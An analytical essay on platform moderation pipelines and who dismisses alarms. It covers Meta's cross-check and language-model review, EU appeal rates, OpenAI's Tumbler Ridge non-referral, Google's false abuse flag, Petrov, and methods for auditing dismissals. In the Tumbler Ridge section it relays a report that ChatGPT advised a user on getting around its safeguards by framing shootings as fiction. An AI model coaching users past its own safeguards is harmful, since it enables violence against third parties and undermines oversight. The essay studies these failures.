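### Delay and unequal treatment

The Oversight Board found that Meta took more than five days on average to reach a final decision on a listed account's post. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One decision took 222 days. Meta told the board that posts get most of their views soon after publication, so a correct removal after five days prevents only a small part of the harm.

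Meta sorted the queue by the severity of the suspected violation, but this did not always work. The board cites news reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it more than a day later. Meta blamed a backlog for the delay. It also told the board that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account.

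Listed users had a second advantage in that their posts were certain to reach reviewers who could apply every exception before Meta removed anything. Only about 0.01% of all content Meta had marked for action reached such reviewers through cross-check. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed under the list system. Meta had a team to enrol every eligible government official, but no systematic way to decide which journalists or human rights defenders to include.

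Meta's first argument for cross-check was scale. It was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Some of these mistakes silence people whose posts matter a great deal, such as journalists reporting on armed groups, or people who repost hate speech aimed at them in order to condemn it. Meta also wanted to avoid offending business partners and their followers. It told the board that it generally put preventing mistaken removals ahead of limiting views of harmful posts, "due to the perception of censorship".

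Decision theory can justify extra review where mistakes do more harm. But a large following increases the harm from both kinds of mistake, since removing a celebrity's harmless post affects millions of people and so does leaving up a harmful one. A large following is therefore a better reason to review a post faster or more carefully than to leave it visible during the review. The board accepted that a system for preventing mistakes could be useful, but concluded that this one served business concerns more directly than human rights.

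Meta judged cross-check by its overturn rate, the share of reviewed posts that reviewers cleared. For listed accounts, this rate ranged from 30% to 90% in different periods. At 30%, Meta eventually found that seven in ten of the posts it had kept up during review broke its rules. A high rate does not show that reviewers were right, because reviewers who cleared everything would score 100%. Meta gave the board no information showing that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were correct. Its own research had found that cross-check exposed people to harmful posts, both by delaying removals and by mistakenly clearing posts.

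### What changed after 2022

The board made 32 recommendations. A March 2023 update to Nick Clegg's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) records that Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, was still assessing one, and declined five. Clegg was then Meta's president of global affairs.

By the middle of 2023, Meta had cleared the backlog of posts from listed accounts. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023) states that resolution time fell by 96% for 90% of cases, compared with the second half of 2022. The remaining 10% could include the longest delays. Meta had also cut a separate list of "technical corrections" by 55%. These exemptions automatically block enforcement of a particular rule against a particular account, so an alarm is dismissed without anyone looking at the post.

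Meta replied that it already removed some extremely severe content awaiting review and reduced the reach of some other content. It declined to publish how many views harmful posts gained because of the delay, which would have been the most direct measure of the harm cross-check causes. It also declined to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that this would attract attackers and people trying to exploit the system. Meta later declined to share how many entities it was adding to the lists.

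The board also wanted Meta to act faster on types of posts that reviewers rarely cleared. Meta agreed to study such patterns but refused to base decisions on past overturn rates, because this could create an assumption of guilt before the review. The objection has some merit when the pattern concerns a language or a region. But Meta has to decide whether to leave a post up while it awaits review, and leaving it up also relies on an assumption about how likely it is to be harmful.

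Cross-check still exists, and Meta renamed the list system Sensitive Entity Secondary Review in 2024. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes how a plan to extend cross-check to more users led Meta to invest further in Dynamic Multi Review, while its most specialised reviewers kept the most sensitive posts. According to MediaPost's summary of internal documents from 2023, seen by the Financial Times, Meta similarly exempted some advertiser accounts spending more than $1,500 a day from advertising restrictions, although people would eventually review those accounts.

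### Second opinions from language models

In January 2025 Meta announced a much broader effort to reduce mistaken removals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had been removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. (The estimate leaves out action against large spam attacks.)

Meta relaxed some of its rules and, for less severe violations, began to rely more on users' reports. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes and worked on fixing them. It raised the confidence threshold for other systems to remove a post, and in some cases required several layers of review. Meta also began using large language models to give a second opinion on some posts before it acted.

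By May 2025 Meta was also using the models to remove posts from reviewers' queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule, so that reviewers could spend their time on likelier violations. This is binding dismissal for the reason given in the second hypothesis. Meta reported that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, but it didn't report how many harmful posts the models wrongly cleared or how many more the reviewers caught with the time saved.

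The choice of model could determine which kind of error increases. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, models trained to follow instructions, labelled too few messages as abusive. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, also trained on human feedback, labelled too many. A second opinion from Flan-T5 would therefore tend to dismiss true alarms, while one from GPT-3.5 would tend to uphold false ones. These models are old, but the study found the same biases across several datasets and prompts, so a platform would have reason to check newer models for them.

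### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes, measured weekly, had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began.

Worldwide figures followed in December, when Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Hannah Nightingale of the Post Millennial reports that this meant at least 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total. By the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

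EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals also fell, by as much as 50% in early 2025, including removals of hateful content and bullying. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them by mistake. If it halved both its correct and its mistaken removals, it would make only 75 mistakes without any improvement in its judgement, and 425 harmful posts that it would previously have removed would stay up.

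Meta's precision apparently improved. If the share of removals that were mistaken fell from about 15% to 9%, there would be 40% fewer mistakes with the same number of removals. For mistakes to fall by 75%, the number of removals would also have to drop by nearly 60%. This calculation is very rough because the 75% applies to the United States and the precision figures to the whole world. Higher precision doesn't prove that reviewers or models classified posts better, because removing only the most obvious violations also raises precision.

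Precision also leaves out misses. Meta's *Precision* explains that staff estimate it by labelling a sample of the content that Meta acted on, so the sample contains no harmful posts that Meta cleared. For those, the closest published measure is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that are views of content that breaks the rules. Meta reported that prevalence stayed roughly the same for most types of violation. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception:

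| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how staff labelled the samples |
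| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's explanation for the second quarter of 2025 is the clearest evidence that preventing mistaken removals had a downside. Meta attributed that quarter's rise directly to its effort to reduce mistakes and took further measures to limit the increase. The rest of the threefold increase is harder to interpret because Meta gives a different reason for nearly every change.

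None of these figures isolates the effect of the language models' second opinions. The second opinions might have prevented many mistakes, or higher thresholds and the shutdown of bad detectors might have prevented nearly all of them. The relaxed rules complicate both measures, because a post that Meta no longer forbids cannot count as a miss, and removing it would count as a mistake. Prevalence also measures views, so it does not distinguish a post that no system flagged from one that a model wrongly cleared. To measure the second opinions' effect, Meta would have to withhold them from a random sample of flagged posts and have people judge the posts in both groups without knowing the model's verdicts.

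### Enforcement by AI in 2026

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever new models consistently beat the existing systems in tests. People still make the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account. In one early test, AI systems found more than twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with an error rate over 60% lower. A higher threshold could not have produced both improvements, so the models were probably better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Meta did not publish the number of posts in the test or explain how it decided which verdicts were right.

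In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcome the possible benefits. But they call on Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They note that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. A model that mistakes a coded threat for a joke would give a harmful post an innocent explanation.

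The latest figures include one success on Facebook, where the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The models were apparently finding violations that other systems had missed, so the decline is little evidence either way of how well they clear alarms.

Meta is also changing how it measures prevalence. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that AI tools would help from the next report onwards. If these tools share a blind spot with the models that clear posts, some wrongly cleared posts will also count as harmless in the prevalence figures. The same report disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled mistaken removals in late 2025.

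### Who appeals

A platform learns from appeals mostly about its mistaken removals. People whose posts are removed usually notice and have a reason to appeal. When a platform wrongly clears a harmful post, the person who wrote it has no reason to complain, and the people it puts at risk may never see it. If software flagged the post and a second reviewer or model cleared it, no user knows it was flagged.

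The European Union's Digital Services Act partly addresses this asymmetry. Article 20 requires online platforms to give users at least six months after a decision to complain through a free internal system. Users can contest the removal of their own posts, and people who reported someone else's post can contest a decision to leave it up. The article also prohibits platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, a rule cited in a question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026). A language model may clear an alarm on its own, but a person must help decide any complaint from the user who reported the post.

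Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified under the act. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that these disputes can concern decisions to leave flagged content online as well as removals and account suspensions. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board.

Only people who reported a post can complain if it stays up. If only the platform's own software flagged the post, nobody can complain. Even someone who reported a post may not know enough to contest the decision. The Oversight Board asked Meta to tell users when a post they reported came from a publicly identified cross-check account and would go through a special procedure, but Meta refused.

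### What reversal rates measure

The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed internally since the act took effect. Maynard, a blogger who analysed the official data for the second half of 2025, found that the largest platforms had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. Google Search recorded another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing their outcomes. Most of the complaints behind both percentages probably concern removals and other restrictions, but neither percentage separates these from complaints about posts left up.

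The dispute bodies overturn decisions at much higher rates. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) covers more than 1,500 decisions the centre made by August 2025. Over three quarters went against the platform, mostly by restoring a post or an account. Euronews (2026), citing the centre's next report, says the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. According to RTÉ, the centre disagreed most often with TikTok, followed by Instagram, Facebook and YouTube.

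| Decisions contested | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints since the act took effect (European Commission) | 165 million | 30% |
| Internal complaints, second half of 2025 (Maynard) | 45.3 million | 39% |
| All dispute bodies, first half of 2025 (European Commission) | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, mostly restorations (Appeals Centre Europe) | Over 1,500 | Over 75% |
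| Appeals Centre Europe, reported hate speech left up (Euronews) | 1,400 | 70% |

People choose which decisions to contest, so a 70% reversal rate doesn't mean that platforms make the wrong decision on 70% of reported hate speech. Suppose a platform leaves up 10,000 reported posts, 500 of them harmful. The people who reported them contest the decisions on 14 of the harmful posts and 6 of the others. A dispute body that made no mistakes would reverse 14 of the 20 contested decisions, or 70%, although the platform was wrong about only 5% of the posts. The other 486 harmful posts would stay up.

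The same problem affects removals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake, which is roughly Meta's reported precision. If 40 of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 45 of the 900 whose posts were correctly removed, reviewers who make no errors will reverse 47% of the removals they examine. If 180 of the 900 appeal, the reversal rate drops to 18%, although the platform has made the same mistakes. A falling reversal rate can mean that a platform is making fewer mistakes or that more people are appealing correct removals.

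Not every reversal means the platform made a mistake. Meta restores posts when circumstances change as well as when it removed them wrongly. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that the centre ruled for the user whenever a platform failed to send it the disputed content. The three quarters of rulings that went against the platforms include these cases, in which the centre had not seen the posts. The 70% figure for hate speech is more informative about mistakes because it covers cases in which the centre reviewed the content.

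Dispute bodies are also hard to compare with one another. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026) notes that they began work at different times and report on different periods. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists removed posts, suspended accounts and content left up among the disputes the centre accepts, and a change in this mix could also alter its overall rate.

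A dispute body's ruling does not bind the platform, so the error may remain. According to the DSA Observatory, User Rights, another of these bodies, found that platforms handled the content as it recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, close to 90% for TikTok and around 13% for Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe still does not receive consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions, so it cannot say how many of the hate speech posts in its 70% figure were removed.

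## Cases in which an alarm was dismissed, or should have been

Transparency reports and appeal records cover thousands of decisions but seldom show who dismissed a particular alarm or why. A well-documented case can show what standard people applied, who had the authority to clear the alarm, and what they stood to lose from each kind of mistake. Such cases can't establish how often a system errs, because people usually hear about a dismissal only after a disaster or a narrow escape. Correct dismissals go unreported, and their number is usually unknown.

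| Case | Source of the alarm | Who could dismiss it | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Software that scans conversations | OpenAI's staff (exactly who is disputed) | Ban the account, don't tell the police | The user killed eight people eight months later |
| Google, February 2021 | Software that scans images | Google's reviewers; the police, for the criminal case | Close the account and report the user | The police found no crime, but the account stayed closed |
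| Soviet missile warning, September 1983 | Satellites | The duty officer and his superiors | Treat the warning as false | No missiles arrived |

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, describes the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Human reviewers considered whether the account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

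On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account. In April, its chief executive Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

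These undisputed facts alone show a problem with the standard, which *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The risk had to be both imminent and credible, which lowers sensitivity just as requiring two positive medical tests does. The attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who correctly judged the threat credible could have concluded that it was not imminent.

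Waiting for a danger to become imminent makes sense if someone keeps watching, but the ban ended the conversations OpenAI could monitor. OpenAI then relied on a separate system to recognise banned users who return, and that system missed her second account. Banning the account without telling anyone else may therefore have made later warning signs harder to find.

### Who made the decision

Reports differ on how OpenAI reached its decision. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. The people suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

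Thirty complaints filed on September 2, 2026 centrally allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the reviewers, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Chris Lehane leads the team, which handles public relations and politics. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for something their client believes but does not know first-hand.

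Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not Lehane, and that public relations and politics play no role in such decisions. British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on September 21. The province claims more broadly that OpenAI's leadership rejected the review team's advice, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested any of these allegations.

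It is unclear from Kwon's published statement whether the reviewers recommended a referral that someone else rejected. If the reviewers concluded that the account fell short of the standard, the standard is the main thing to fix. If managers or lawyers overruled them, the people who had read the conversations did not make the final decision, although a second opinion from someone less alarmed can also be right. The case supports keeping dismissal decisions independent of people with an interest in the outcome only if the global affairs team made this one.

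Even without improper influence, a company has reasons not to raise an alarm. A needless referral may anger the user and lead to a news story about surveillance, while a failure to make a needed one usually stays hidden. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who profit from them. The lawsuits now give OpenAI a reason to err toward making referrals.

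### What the courts may reveal

On November 18, OpenAI and Altman asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. According to McIntyre, they argue that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argued that ChatGPT had played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If the judge agrees that OpenAI and Altman had no duty to warn the police, the cases could end without any finding about who overruled whom.

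Most recently, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She set their release for December 8, but withheld the passages about weapons and explosives while the parties work out how to seal them.

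Outsiders could use the conversations to apply OpenAI's standard to the material its reviewers had. They would have to separate the first account's messages from the second's, since the reviewers could not have known in June what she would write later. The messages also cannot show who made the decision. Internal documents might, but OpenAI is resisting an order to give some of its documents to British Columbia's privacy commissioner, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

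A Mother Jones article, as summarised by The Canadian Press, bears directly on the first hypothesis. It reports that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. Fiction is one of the most common innocent explanations for violent writing, so if the report is right, a dangerous user learned to supply the kind of context that a dismissal role looks for. That does not mean the tactic misled the human reviewers, who flagged her conversations as serious enough for a ban.

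### The process after the shooting

By April 2026, when OpenAI published an account of its review process, investigators were using structured criteria to assess the most serious cases, and mental health and behavioural experts were advising on difficult ones. OpenAI no longer requires a user to have mentioned a target, a means and a time before it treats a risk as imminent and credible. The duty to act also seems firmer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* had said that reviewers *can* report an imminent threat, but the company now states that it does report them.

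Users can appeal a ban, but nobody outside OpenAI is in a position to appeal a decision not to call the police.

OpenAI has not made clear when it loosened its criteria. O'Leary dates its work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter of February 26, but Global News got no answer when it asked exactly when the changes took effect. If OpenAI adopted them before the shooting, it could have reviewed the accounts it had decided not to refer and found this one in time. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon later asked for a similar review, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year. Such a review would show how many past dismissals the new criteria reverse, but not how many of those users were dangerous.

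On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the looser criteria raised the number, or how many referrals concerned real threats. A report covering the second half of 2026 is due early in 2027, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans. Without that number and the number of cases its reviewers dismiss, outsiders can infer little about the threshold for referral from the number of referrals.

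One of the two news reports that OpenAI offered as evidence of success is about a Brazilian farmer. According to Rijo, the authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. Police held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI passed on his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life or led police to jail a man over messages that looked different in context.

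### Would a lower threshold have helped?

A lower threshold would probably have led to a referral. O'Leary states that OpenAI would refer the same account under its current criteria. But the company made this judgement knowing what had happened, and hindsight makes warning signs look clearer. The allegation that two reviewers wanted to alert the police is better evidence, if true, because they formed their view beforehand.

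It is much less certain that a referral would have prevented the shooting. British Columbia contends in its lawsuit that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". For a call to do that, the police would have had to take the report seriously, find grounds to act, and do something whose effect lasted eight months. A visit in June might have led to treatment or kept her away from guns, but it might also have ended after a short conversation at the door.

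The burden of a lower threshold depends on how many other people would be referred. OpenAI has recently made about 800 referrals a year. Suppose its reviewers examine the accounts of 10,000 users a year for violent content, and five of those users will go on to attempt an attack. If the 800 referrals include two of the five, and a looser standard produces 4,000 referrals that include four, each additional attacker comes with about 1,600 needless referrals. If the police then stop one attack in four, preventing one more attack takes about 6,400 referrals. All these numbers except the 800 are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same pattern, because people who write about violence vastly outnumber those who commit it.

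If the threshold for raising an alarm depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed one, even 6,400 needless referrals could be worth making to prevent the murder of eight people, provided each led to nothing worse than a phone call. The answer is less clear if armed officers arrive at the homes of novelists and of people who confided a violent thought while in distress. Each referral also discloses a private conversation to the state, and users who expect this may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have steered them towards help. If every AI company lowered its threshold, the police would have a long queue of mostly false alarms, and officers would tire like the reviewers in the second hypothesis.

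A company has options between staying silent and calling the police, and these make false alarms less harmful if it lowers its threshold for acting. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their child's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the child's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. Parental alerts might have mattered in a case like Van Rootselaar's, since she had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor, according to the judge quoted by The Canadian Press. But the alerts work only if a parent has linked the accounts, and a user can avoid them by opening a secret second account.

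Canada could also set the threshold by law instead of leaving it to the companies. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, wants one national standard for when companies must alert the police. Geist argues for more transparency instead of more police reporting. Under a legal standard, companies would no longer be free to dismiss alarms for their own convenience, but a badly chosen standard would lead them all to make the same mistake.

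### A father's photographs

American companies already report apparent child sexual abuse material at a far lower threshold. US law obliges them to report what they find on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, about 300 times its recent quarterly rate of referrals over violence. Much of the gap must exist because an illegal image is itself an offence, while a violent conversation usually isn't. But the law also pushes companies to report, since it fines them for knowingly failing to do so and largely protects them from being sued over the reports they make.

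In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported on a false alarm involving a father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper called Mark. In February 2021, his young son had a painful swelling in the genital area. A nurse asked the parents for photographs before a video appointment, and Mark took some with his phone. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. The phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible abuse. Mark lost access to his Google account two days after taking the pictures.

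People had several chances to dismiss the alarm in this pipeline. Google's human reviewers, who check flagged images before the company reports them, upheld the alarm. Mark then appealed and explained his son's illness, but Google refused to restore his account. The San Francisco police obtained the contents of the account with a warrant, and their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He could not reach Mark by phone or email because both had depended on Google. Mark sent Google the police report, but it still refused to restore the account.

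The innocent explanation was true and easy to verify, since a clinic had requested the pictures and kept a record of the appointment. But the reviewers were judging the images, and Google told Hill that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness. Google also said that a later review had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video and guessed that it showed a private family moment. A reviewer with only the pictures might reasonably have sent the case on. Rejecting Mark's appeal after the police had looked at the whole account and cleared him is much harder to justify.

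In both this case and the Tumbler Ridge case, the company and the police could have judged the same alarm differently. OpenAI decided by itself not to alert the police, so they had no chance to assess the alarm. Google's alarm did reach the police, but their dismissal ended only the criminal investigation, and the account stayed closed. The law required Google to report the alarm but did not require it to keep the account closed. Google had little to gain from restoring one customer's account and a great deal to lose if that customer turned out to be an abuser.

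Hill found a second father, in Houston, with a nearly identical story. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021. If one in 1,000 of those decisions was wrong, 270 people lost their accounts by mistake, but two cases are too few to show whether the true number is closer to ten or ten thousand. Most of the other alarms may well have been correct, and some probably led the police to children in danger.

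### Petrov's missile warning

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, made the best-known correct dismissal. On September 26, 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Its computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very tense, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before. Petrov told his superiors that the warning was false. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

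Petrov said in later interviews that he had learned to expect a huge number of missiles in an American attack, so five made no sense. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it, and operators looking for the missiles by other means had seen nothing. The computer had not used any of this information, and a role that argues against alarms needs information of this kind to do its job well.

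Petrov was far from certain, though, and told the BBC in 2013 that he had put the odds at about even. In nearly any other pipeline, a reviewer who thought an alarm had a 50% chance of being real would uphold it at once. Petrov's case was different because a false alarm could have led to nuclear war. Dismissing a real attack would have been catastrophic too, but ground radar would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, so his dismissal was not quite final. An OpenAI reviewer who drops a case has no similar check to correct a mistake, and needless contact with the police does far less harm than a nuclear war. Petrov's example therefore doesn't support dismissing alarms in general when they are as likely as not to be true.

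Petrov's main argument, that there were too few missiles for a real attack, was not a safe rule, despite the good outcome. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers would dismiss a small attack could have started with one aimed at the country's leaders. It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, as people often say he did. He could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows whether the officers and politicians above him would have ordered a strike based on a warning that radar did not confirm.

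The army gave Petrov no reward. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm, and he believed that honouring him would have meant blaming the people responsible for the satellite system.

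## How to set and check the balance

An organisation that investigates only the alarms its dismissal role upholds will almost always think the role is working well. In the running example of 10,000 items, reviewers would confirm about 40 dangers among the 80 surviving alarms and would know of no misses, so the pipeline would seem to catch every danger when it actually catches 81% of them. The organisation can find this out only by checking some of the alarms it dismissed.

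### Why ordinary records flatter a pipeline

Statisticians call this error *verification bias*. It is common in medicine because doctors seldom order a biopsy for someone whose scan looked normal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had this bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a clinic that scans 500 people for cancer. Of the 100 people whose scans look abnormal, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have cancer. Of the 400 whose scans look normal, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

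In 1983 Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that scales the biopsy results in each group up to the whole group. Two thirds of the biopsies after abnormal scans found cancer, so about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans probably have it. One in eight of the biopsies after normal scans found cancer, so about 50 of the 400 people with normal scans probably have it. The scan therefore found about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

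For a dismissal role, the same correction gives

retention = K / (K + D × s)

where K is the number of real alarms the role kept, D is the number of alarms it dismissed, and s is the share of audited dismissals that turn out to be real. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to several tests by making a separate estimate for each combination of results. In a pipeline, the combinations are items that were flagged and kept, flagged and dismissed, or never flagged.

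The correction assumes that the audited dismissals are typical of the rest. This assumption fails if an organisation reopens a case only when someone complains or an analyst has a bad feeling about it. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that estimates become biased when the decision to check a patient depends on more than the test result. Auditors should therefore pick dismissals at random.

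Even a valid correction is imprecise when it rests on only a few misses. In the cancer example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 people with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. Finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

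### How many dismissals to audit

In the running example, about 7 of the 763 dismissed alarms (0.93%) are real. If auditors draw dismissals at random from many such batches, the chance that a sample of n contains no real alarm is (1 − 0.0093)^n. For a sample of 100, that is 39%. Auditors need to sample about 320 dismissals for a 95% chance of finding at least one real alarm.

Finding one real alarm proves that the role loses some, but it doesn't measure how many. With 320 audited dismissals, the estimate of retention depends heavily on luck:

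| Real alarms found among 320 dismissals | Estimated number lost per batch | Estimated retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 94% |
| 3 | 7.2 | 85% |
| 6 | 14.3 | 74% |

The true retention is 85%, and none of these results would be very surprising.

A clean audit is easy to overrate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of the "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. An audit of 100 dismissals that finds no real dangers is therefore compatible with up to 3% of dismissals being real dangers. In the running example, 3% would be 23 lost dangers per batch, three times the actual number.

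The rule also determines how large an audit has to be. Dismissing alarms is worthwhile only if the share of dismissed alarms that were real dangers is below p*, the threshold set by how bad each of the two errors is. An audit that finds no real dangers can establish this only if it covers at least 3/p* dismissals, which is about 300 if a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and about 3,000 if it is 1,000 times as bad.

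Auditors can catch more wrongly dismissed alarms by checking some types more heavily than others. The agent that Xiong and Zhang tested on security alarms wrongly dismissed about 1% of real alarms of one type and 85% of another, so a simple random sample could consist mostly of dismissals that are rarely wrong. Suppose 5 of the 7 lost alarms are of a type that makes up only 60 of the 763 dismissals. Auditing about 35 dismissals of that type gives a 95% chance of finding a real alarm. The auditors then have to weight their findings. If they check half of that type and a tenth of everything else, each real alarm they find counts as two if it is of that type and as ten otherwise.

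Random audits are nearly useless for finding dangers that the detector never flagged. The example has 2.5 such dangers among about 9,160 unflagged items, so auditors would have to read about 11,000 items for a 95% chance of finding one.

### Planting known dangers

An organisation can plant dangers itself, instead of searching for them, and count how many the role keeps. If the role keeps 85% of dangers, planting about 200 is enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. If it keeps 300 out of 300, its true rate for dangers of that kind is probably at least 99%.

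Airports routinely test baggage screeners with software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Screeners learn at once whether they caught the planted item. At many airports, a European Union rule requires those who miss too many to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the planted items.

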